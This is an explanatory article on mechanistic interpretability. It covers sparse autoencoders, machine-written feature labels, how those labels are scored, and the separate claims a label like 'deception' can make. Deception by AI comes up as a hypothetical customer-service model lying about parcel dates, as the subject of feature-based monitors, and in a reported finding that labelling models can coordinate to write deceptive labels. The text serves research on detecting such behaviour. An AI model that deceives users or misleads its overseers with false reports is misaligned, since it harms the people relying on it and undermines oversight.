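# Value-laden labels on the internals of AI models and the safety conclusions drawn from them

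## How parts of a model get names, and what a value-laden name claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computation inside it. Developers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the methods the trained model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes the result as a gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Researchers try to narrow this gap by examining the trained model's parts, and when they isolate one that seems to have a function, they name it.

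Many of these names are plain descriptions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found parts of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer Anthropic, that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transit infrastructure. They described other parts with the words deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Labels like these are value-laden, meaning that they convey approval, disapproval or a warning as well as a description. People who hear that a "deception" part was active usually draw conclusions about the model's character, which they would not do for a "transit infrastructure" part. Whether those conclusions are right depends on what the researcher had tested before choosing the label.

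### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them. This list, called the activation, holds the information the model has computed so far about the token in its context, in a form people cannot read directly.

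The obvious part of a model to interpret first is the neuron, a single unit inside a layer that outputs a single number. Anthropic (2023) explained that much of the field stopped using neurons as the unit to interpret because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. A common example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A direction here is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of it. If networks store concepts this way, it makes more sense to name directions, which researchers call features, than to name neurons.

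To find the features they train a second, smaller network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues give two equations for it, here in slightly simpler notation. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

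$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *x* is the activation, and *w* with the index *i* is a list of weights the autoencoder has learned to detect feature *i*. The dot means that the two lists are multiplied number by number and the products added up. The *b* terms are learned offsets. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The *d* with index *i* is the feature's direction, its entry in the dictionary. Training penalises both the gap between the original activation and the rebuilt one and the total feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time.

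In a toy case, every activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary holds three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Someone has looked at the texts that activate these features and labelled them "food", "money" and "betrayal". The encoder weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−½, −½), and the offsets are all zero. Suppose a sentence about a baker's bill has the activation (3, 1). The weighted sums are 3 for food, 1 for money and −2 for betrayal, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The decoder then computes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), which is exactly the original activation. If a sentence about a broken oath has the activation (−2, −2), only betrayal fires, at strength 2, and the decoder again rebuilds the activation exactly.

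A sentence about a poisoned dinner might contain food at strength 2 and betrayal at strength 2. Its activation is then (2, 0) + (−2, −2) = (0, −2). The encoder gives 0 for food, 0 for money and 1 for betrayal, and the decoder rebuilds (−1, −1), so the food is lost. Representing three features with two numbers works only if features that interfere with each other rarely occur together. Removing the words "food", "money" and "betrayal" would not change any number in the calculation.

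Even large dictionaries are incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. That leaves up to 35% of the variance outside any feature that could be labelled. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

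An autoencoder produces directions, or features, without labels. A person, or more often another language model, labels each feature by looking at the passages on which it fires most strongly and writing down what they have in common. In *DECODE*, a system for diagnosing bad labels, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the simple examples of a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which gets a label about mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which gets a label about typing errors. They also point out the basic difficulty in judging labels, which is that there are no known correct ones to compare them with.

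### Contrast vectors, probes and steering

In two other methods, researchers start with the name. To make a contrast vector for dishonesty, a researcher collects, say, a hundred dishonest statements and a hundred honest ones on the same subjects, averages the model's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting direction is called "dishonesty" before anyone has checked what it responds to. If the two sets are poorly matched, for example because the dishonest statements happen to be longer or more emotional, the direction will also reflect length or emotion but will still be called "dishonesty".

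A probe is a simple classifier. A researcher trains it on activations labelled with the right answers ("dishonest", "honest") to predict the answer from the activation. In their history of the field, Barez and colleagues write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in model activations. They add that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. A probe may well succeed by using information that the model never uses.

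Researchers test this by steering. While the model runs, they replace the activation *x* with *x* + α*d*, where *d* is the direction under test and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. They then observe how this affects the output.

Researchers name whole circuits and single tokens as well as directions. Anthropic (2025) describes features as building blocks and circuits as the processes by which those features interact. A token can get a name when researchers conclude that the activity at its position in the text carries a concept.

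Since autumn 2026, the neuron has again been a candidate for the basic unit of interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that the field misread its early evidence, including the cat-and-car kind, and that networks never needed untangling. Cammarata treats the positive and negative outputs of a neuron as separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as "one thing".

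The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests written descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier than a comparison with text on a related subject.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A writer under the name inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, does not accept that this makes networks easy to read. The writer measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly as good.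 From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold, which leaves more neurons to interpret in the larger model.

The choice of unit matters less for value-laden labels than one might expect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even with neurons as the unit, someone still had to decide that "harmful text" was the right label for them.

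### Five things the word "deception" may claim

A feature might activate most strongly on a scene with Iago, a confidence trickster's memoir, a news report about an embezzler and several pages of spy fiction. A labelling model might then name it "deception". A person who repeats that label could be making any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is about topic, for example that feature 20,417 fires on text about deception. The passages on which it fires most strongly support this claim but don't settle it, because at lower strengths the feature may be responding to suspense, or to crime of any sort. A researcher has to sample passages across the whole range of strengths, and also test whether the feature fires on neighbouring subjects. Templeton and colleagues test one half of the claim, which they call "specificity", by checking whether the concept is reliably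 present in the text when the feature is active. The converse, that the feature fires whenever the concept is present, can fail separately. Kim and colleagues describe a known defect called absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to fire in some arbitrary cases, where another feature fires instead.

A model might lie to a customer by saying that a parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday when the order record in its prompt gives Thursday. The detection claim is that feature 20,417 fires here because the model itself is being deceptive, even though the exchange is about parcels. Evidence for the topic claim doesn't support this, since an honest plot summary of *Othello* would set the feature off and the parcel lie might not. To test the detection claim, a researcher needs cases in which the model demonstrably had the right answer and gave a wrong one, paired with honest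 answers to similar questions, and a count of how often the feature fires in each group. When Templeton and colleagues published their own deception features, they warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

Even if feature 20,417 fires on every lie about parcels, it may still be a by-product that plays no part in producing the lies, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. The claim that the feature makes lying more or less likely is causal, and has to be tested by steering. Researchers suppress the feature, see whether the lies become rarer, and check that the model can still do everything else. As a control, they also need to steer the model along a random direction at the same strength, because any large enough change to its activations will disturb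 it.

A label based on what activates a part of a model can miss what that part does, even when the label looks secure. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) replicated Anthropic's steering work on a different model and reproduced the core findings. In the same study, amplifying a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's completion of "An example for a bird is" from "hummingbird" to "American Robin", not to a pigeon. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name John to the output, whether the prompt concerns the Gospel writer or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The automatic description of when the neuron fires omits the name.

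A stronger claim, the attitude claim, is that the model intends to deceive or regards what it is doing as wrong. Even a clean steering result doesn't establish this. Amplifying 20,417 might produce more false statements without any intention to mislead the customer, because it disrupts the model's access to the order record or shifts the model into the voice of a character who lies. Stronger evidence of intent would be that the activity depends on what the model represents the customer as believing, that the lie changes when a different falsehood would serve the same end, and that it stops when the truth would serve that end as well. Evidence of intent still wouldn't show that the model regards the act as wrong, since people intend many things they see nothing wrong with. The extent to which a language model can have such attitudes is disputed, so part of the argument is over what would count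 as evidence.

The last claim is that what the feature stands for is bad and that somebody should do something about it. Measurement alone can't establish this. A model that bluffs at poker intends to mislead, and so does one that plays the villain at a user's request or keeps a surprise party secret. To show that a model that intends to mislead is also doing wrong, one needs an ethical argument about who is misled, about what, and whether they agreed to it.

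The claims above are ordered from weaker-sounding to stronger-sounding, but a stronger-sounding claim does not always imply the weaker ones. Steering a feature can change how often a model lies even if the feature is inactive during most of its lies, so the causal claim can be true when the detection claim is false. Nor does the need for a response always depend on intent. A customer-service model that misleads thousands of people about their parcels calls for a response whether or not it intends anything.

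Which claims need to be true depends on what the label is used for. A monitor can use a feature that is only a by-product, as long as it fires when it should. Reducing lying by suppressing the feature requires the causal claim but not the attitude claim. Calling the model dishonest in the way one would call a colleague dishonest requires nearly all of the claims.

### McDermott's warning

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized the names that AI programmers gave to pieces of their programs. He called them wishful mnemonics, a mnemonic being the memorable word a programmer picks to stand for a routine or a data structure. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and is the person most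 likely to be misled. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether one could convince oneself or anybody else that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, quotes McDermott's second version of the test, for programs that stored knowledge as a web of linked words. Such a program might record that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. If someone renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program records that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". The program loses nothing from the renaming, because all the meaning was in the reader's head.

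Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, used the phrase 45 years later to name one of four fallacies behind overconfidence about AI. Her examples include IBM's statement that its Watson system "understands context and nuance in seven languages" and a DeepMind researcher's remark that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win". She argues that even when experts mean such words as shorthand, the words mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape how the experts themselves think. She makes the same point about benchmarks, which researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. When a machine outscores people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, a headline announces that computers are getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell's argument about names does not depend on her 2021 claims about the limits of machines, many of which are now out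 of date.

McDermott's point also applies to features, except that his programmers were naming code they had written. The name UNDERSTAND described what the programmer wanted a loop to do, and anyone who doubted it could read the code to see what the loop did. Features come out of training, and nobody designed them. Someone labelling an SAE feature has some evidence that the programmer lacked, because the feature did fire on the passages behind the label, but they have no source code to consult and, as Kim and colleagues stress, no correct answer to compare the label with. Contrast vectors and probes are closer to McDermott's case, because the researcher chooses the word first and then looks for something to attach it to.

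McDermott's advice is easy to follow here because every feature already has a number that can serve as its G0034. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is 34M/31164353 in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Anyone can take a sentence such as "the deception feature was active while the model answered", replace "deception" with the feature's number, and check what the data still support. Numbers alone would be impractical for daily work, though. Dictionaries typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to Kim and colleagues, and nobody can search that many for something relevant to fraud without words to search by. Some researchers use labels but state how they should be read. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, gives a few features short labels to help readers follow its tables, and describes them as "brief interpretability anchors, not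 as definitive names".

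## Automatic labelling of features and how the labels are scored

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels that researchers search and quote. This practice is called auto-interpretation. A language model usually scores the labels too, by using each one to predict where the feature fires in other passages. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

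### From activations to a one-line label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. They gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in the older and smaller GPT-2 had fired, showed how strongly it fired at each token, and asked for a short explanation of the pattern. Anthropic researchers soon applied the procedure to SAE features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, then built Delphi, an open-source pipeline for labelling whole dictionaries of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline step by step.

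The pipeline first runs the model being studied over 10 million tokens of general text and records where each feature fires and how strongly. A feature that never fires can't get a label, and in one dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired. For each of the others, the pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fired and marks the tokens it fired on. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, receives the marked passages and the firing strengths and writes one short description of the feature. In an example from a July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", and most people would label that feature "idioms".

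Cost was the main obstacle at first. In the same post, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. A year later, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features.

The label depends a good deal on which passages the labelling model gets. If it gets only the top-activating examples, it tends to write a concise label that fits them but misses much of what else activates the feature. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths helps, but Paulo and colleagues found that it can produce labels too broad to be informative. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a post on the forum LessWrong, put the weaker activations at more than 98% of a feature's activations and describe them as much noisier than the clean-looking top examples.

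### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A model that has only the label guesses how strongly the feature fires at each token of some test passages, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real strengths:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

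Here *a* is the true strength at token *t*, *a* with a hat is the guess, and the bars mark averages over all tokens. A perfect label would give 1 and a useless one about 0.

EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is just "the word stop", and the test passage is "They said don't stop at the stop", with each word counted as one token. The feature fires at strength 8 on the first "stop" and nowhere else, but the simulating model predicts 8 for both. The correlation between the actual and predicted strengths is about 0.65, so the label's breadth lowers its score. But researchers usually run simulation on a mix of top-activating passages and random ones. The top passages would all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and the random ones would rarely contain "stop", so the over-broad label would score almost as well as the right one.

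Simulation is also expensive. In EleutherAI's measurements, scoring five passages took about 24,000 tokens of prompt, against fewer than 800 for the two cheaper methods it proposed. In detection, a scoring model gets the label and a set of whole passages, and says which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model says whether the marked tokens fit the label. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Both methods commonly report balanced accuracy:

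$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of other passages rejected})$$

Paulo and colleagues added intervention scoring for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. To compute the score, researchers amplify or otherwise change the feature while the model writes, and measure how much easier it becomes for a scoring model to guess the feature's description from the resulting text. One feature they found makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input text that activates it.

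### A good score for a rare feature

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the passages that activate a feature and those that don't, even though the second group is far larger. Suppose a labelling model gives the label "deception" to a feature that fires only on passages about stage magic, which make up one passage in 1,000. Using this label, a scoring model correctly predicts that the feature fires on 90% of the magic passages, but it wrongly predicts the same for 5% of the others because they contain fraud, lies or other kinds of trick. The balanced accuracy is (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%, which looks excellent.

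Of 100,000 passages, 100 are about magic, and the label picks out 90 of them. It also picks out 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 passages that match the label, or about 1.8%, activate the feature. This share is the label's precision. Its recall is 90%, the share of the passages about magic that it picks out. Real features are often rarer. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a feature below 0.01%, and at one passage in 10,000 the same label's precision falls to about 0.2%.

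Some inferences from the label are still sound. When the feature fires, the text is about deception in some sense about nine times in ten. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has a feature for deception, because such a feature would also fire on frauds and lies, and this one fires on almost none of them.

The usual tests use too few random passages to reliably detect labels that are too broad. EleutherAI's detection test used 50 activating passages and 20 random ones. If a label wrongly matches 5% of passages that don't activate the feature, a test with 20 such passages has about a 36% chance of finding no errors. For half the passages that match the label to be true cases, the error rate would have to be below 0.1%, which is too low to measure with 20 random passages. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak check on precision and suggested taking counterexamples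 from similar features.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring measures by corrupting the record of where a concept occurs. In one check they deleted half of the true occurrences, and in the other they added extra ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both checks, but only five of the 18 did. Correlation over all the data passed, but correlation on the usual mix of top and random passages failed. Recall alone also failed, and this is what researchers measure when they look at top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits. In the paper's example of a neuron that fires on pets, the label "animal" scores as well on recall as "pet".

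### Labels that score well and still fail

A single score can hide several kinds of mismatch between a feature and its description. *FADE*, a set of tests by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, separates four of them. For clarity, a language model writes new passages from the description, and the researchers check whether the feature fires more on those than on ordinary text. Responsiveness and purity both use natural passages that a model has rated for the presence of the concept. Responsiveness is high if passages with the concept activate the feature more strongly than passages without it. Purity is high if the strong activations occur only on passages with the concept. For faithfulness, the researchers steer the feature at several strengths and count how often the concept turns up in what the model writes:

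$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

*R*₀ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the share at the most effective steering strength. If the concept appears in 2% of outputs when the feature is set to zero and in 20% at the most effective strength, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.18.

Puri and colleagues ran their tests on 1,000 randomly chosen features or neurons at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the rating model. The table gives average scores for three sources of labels. The first is Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their passages and labels.

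| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Top examples, with a prompt improved by Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Tokens that the feature promotes in the output | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

A better prompt improved clarity, responsiveness and purity but did not change faithfulness. In another comparison, on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. In one example, a feature for having something "under one's belt" was labelled "belt". That label is close enough to score well on natural text, but new sentences about belts don't activate the feature.

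A feature can have an accurate label and still fail to fire on some text that fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature for "harmful requests". Seeing the requests that activate it doesn't reveal which harmful requests it misses. To test for such misses without using labels, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages on which it fired. They applied this test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B.

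Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with label scores of 0.9 or more, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation can't explain most of these failures. People who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The 6% share is small, but the study had already excluded features that were rare or that stopped firing when their passages were shortened. A monitor built on one particular "harmful requests" feature depends on whether that feature is among the 6%, which its label score can't establish.

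A label may also fit many features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplied 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to a choice among roughly seven features.

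The most common labels in this collection are all about grammar, so shared labels may be rarer in a dictionary as a whole. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared at least as often as these, but did not test this. A phrase like "the deception feature" implies that there is only one. If a dictionary has seven features with that label, a result about one may not hold for the other six, and detection scoring won't reveal the difference because it never compares similar features. McCann proposes a score that measures whether a label helps a scoring model tell passages that activate the labelled feature from passages that activate a similar one.

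Some features have no pattern for a label to describe. Three interpretability researchers used Kim and colleagues' *DECODE* system to sort all 16,384 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B into five categories. They judged 45 to 51% of the features well explained. They attributed most of the rest, 43 to 46% of the dictionary, to noisy activation, meaning that the feature fired on passages with nothing in common. Only a minority of the failures came from labels that had missed a real pattern. A labelling model will still write a label for a noisy feature, and that label will look like any other in a search.

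These percentages are rough because each researcher gave a final category by hand to about 100 features, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest much less reliably. Firmer evidence about the scores comes from a comparison on 233 hand-sorted features, for which one author prepared reference answers with help from Claude Opus 4.8. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by score thresholds alone, 58% of the noisy features were classed as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The human researchers recognised between 67% and 87% of the noisy features.

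McCann cites Heap and colleagues, who found that auto-interpretation scores are similar whether the autoencoder was trained on a real language model or on an untrained one with random weights. McCann also cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability scores. A plausible reason is that even an untrained network turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a feature can fire on a single word and get an accurate label. A good score is then evidence that a description fits some text, but much weaker evidence that the model has learned the concept or uses it.

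### Problems in the test itself

Researchers have also found problems in how the tests are built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2. Neuronpedia cuts most of the passages that activate a feature so that the token with the strongest activation is in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. A rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on that reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

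There is little sign that the language models exploited this shortcut. For each model, the shortcut gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases, and the model rarely followed it in those cases. Chen also built a cleaner test from natural passages cut at random points. A commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 over 49 features with the right labels, and 0.013 with the labels shuffled among the features. The labels therefore carry information about when features fire, but a score of 0.84 means little without knowing what a rule that doesn't use the label would score on the same items.

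Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 features in each of two models, changing the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the labelling model or the wording of the label. Average scores hardly changed, but the ranking of features did. On three of the four measures, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance. The draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on the smaller model, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. If a "deception" feature is chosen because its label scored highest, that score may largely reflect which passages were drawn.

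### Agents, human experts and other ways of describing a feature

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests labels before accepting them, using several language models in different roles. An explainer proposes several descriptions of a feature from text that strongly activates it, and a designer writes new passages to test them. An analyser then observes how strongly the feature responds to those passages, and a reviewer accepts, rejects or refines each description. The cycle repeats until the reviewer accepts a description. For a feature labelled "deception", the designer could write an honest account of how a card trick works, and then a lie about a delivery date that never mentions lying. Han and colleagues report that their descriptions are significantly better than those from earlier methods at predicting activations and at producing text that activates the feature.

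Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent of this kind after examining Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and finding fault with 19. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The agent sometimes produced much better labels. For one feature that seemed to be about video, it tested sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and identified the pattern as recorded evidence.

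On the 27 features scored with every method, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human interpretability experts, who could test prompts and steer the model, averaged 67.6% and beat both tools on only one feature. On detection alone, the experts scored 58.0%.

The scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble applying labels with qualifications, so an expert's lower score doesn't mean the expert understood the feature less well than the tool did. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. For another, an expert worked out that the feature anticipates a coming word related to applications and scored 55%, while Delphi described the preceding text and scored 85.5%. The agent adapted to the scoring. In one run it made 45 attempts at rewording a label to gain two percentage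 points, and it seldom used its steering tool, because steering results didn't raise the score. The sample is small and comes from one dictionary, and the authors draw only weak conclusions from it. The agent costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so labelling a million features would cost at least $390,000.

Features can also be scored without labels. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a judge five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small model and were right 64% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Researchers can use the method to check whether a feature has a pattern that people can recognise, which the noisy features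 in Kim and colleagues' dictionary lack, but not to decide what to call the pattern. Two people might both spot the intruder every time and still disagree over whether the other four passages are about deception or suspense.

Other researchers describe a feature by its effect on the output. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on seemingly random function words and punctuation, and that Llama could not explain from the passages. The feature promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself", so it evidently prepares the model to write a feminine pronoun. In the table above, labels based on promoted tokens have the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity, as expected of descriptions that contain no information about what activates the feature.

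Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derived feature descriptions from the model's weights, without a text corpus or a labelling model. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into scores for the next token. If the ten highest-scoring tokens belonged together, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen", the feature had a readable meaning. They then removed readable features while the model ran, and compared the effect on the top token with that of removing unreadable features of matched size. The readable feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This gives causal evidence for the descriptions, but only about a quarter of features in the two Gemma models had a readable meaning.

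In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to put a feature's direction into words. The method is related to activation verbalizers, which translate whole activations. They insert the direction into the model and train it to produce the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia, after filtering out poor labels. On new features picked at random from those with the best existing labels, the largest version's labels agreed with the existing ones up to 56.1% of the time. Meng and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because the reference labels are themselves inferred from example passages. If the reference labels tend to use dramatic words, a model trained on them will probably do the same.

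### Why a good score supports at most a topic claim

In detection scoring, a scoring model checks whether a feature's label matches passages from collections of web pages, encyclopedia articles and code, which people mostly wrote. Despite its name, the method does not test the detection claim from the previous section, that a feature fires when the model itself does what the label names. A feature labelled "deception" might score 95% on such passages without anyone having checked whether it fires when the model lies.

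Faithfulness and intervention scoring involve steering the model, after which a rating model checks whether the labelled concept appears in the output. These scores are evidence that a feature affects the topic of the output, which is different from affecting the model's honesty. Amplifying a "deception" feature could make the model write more stories about swindlers, and the label would score well even though every story was an honest answer to a request for fiction. The same label would probably score badly on a feature that made the model misstate delivery dates, since a false date doesn't look like text about deception. None of the scores is evidence about whether the model intends anything, or whether what the feature represents is bad.

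### Where the loaded words come from

The choice of passages shown to a labelling model can make a label more alarming than the feature warrants. For example, a feature might respond whenever one person knows something another doesn't. It might fire most strongly on passages about spies and unfaithful husbands, less on sealed bids and medical confidentiality, and least on surprise parties. A labelling model that sees only the top passages could reasonably write "deception". If it saw passages from the whole range, it might write "information that one party lacks", which is less alarming and fits better. Simulation on the usual mix of top and random passages could give both labels a good score.

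The labelling model may also bias labels towards harm. Developers train these models to be alert to harm, so a model given ten passages about locks and alarms might write "burglary" where a locksmith would have written "home security". *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, a 2025 study, provides some indirect evidence. Researchers asked language models why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic, and the explanations were "overaligned with safety norms" and seldom mentioned details of the comments. But the models were explaining their own moderation mistakes, which is a different task from labelling features.

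No published study appears to have measured directly whether labelling models use alarming or moral words more often than neutral ones that fit the same feature equally well. A fairly simple study could do this. Blind human judges could first identify features for which a loaded and a neutral description are equally accurate. Researchers could then have several models label those features and count how often each model used the loaded description.

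The usual scores would probably not expose such a habit. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels, detection scores for individual features stayed largely the same. They did not compare loaded with neutral wording, but if a scoring model accepts nearly the same passages for "burglary" as for "home security", the two labels will get nearly the same score. Checking with a second language model helps only if it has different habits. Puri and colleagues list bias in the rating model among the limitations of their tests, and Kim and colleagues, who compare labels from three models, warn that agreement among them may reflect shared biases. Kim and colleagues also cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, so a labelling model might even mislead on purpose.

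Some researchers try to prevent loaded labels through the instructions they give the labelling model. The prompt in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a set of moral categories, such as care and fairness, but allows the answer "none" and includes the instruction "Do not force morality; many features are not moral." This is a sensible precaution, but the features were hardly a neutral sample, because the researchers had selected them for their closeness to directions they had already built for moral concepts. They also tested the features separately by steering, rather than resting their case on the labels.

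Safety researchers often select features this way, searching the dictionary for a word they are worried about. Meng and colleagues call this top-down localisation, and point out that it depends on human hypotheses about which concepts to look for and how to define them. It also brings back the base-rate problem. Suppose that 10 features in a dictionary of 16,384 respond to deception and carry that label, and that the labelling model mistakenly gives the same label to one in 1,000 of the others. A search for "deception" then returns about 26 features, of which about 16 are mislabelled, even though the labelling model avoided this mistake for 99.9% of the features unrelated to deception.

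## Features labelled "deception", tested on models that lie

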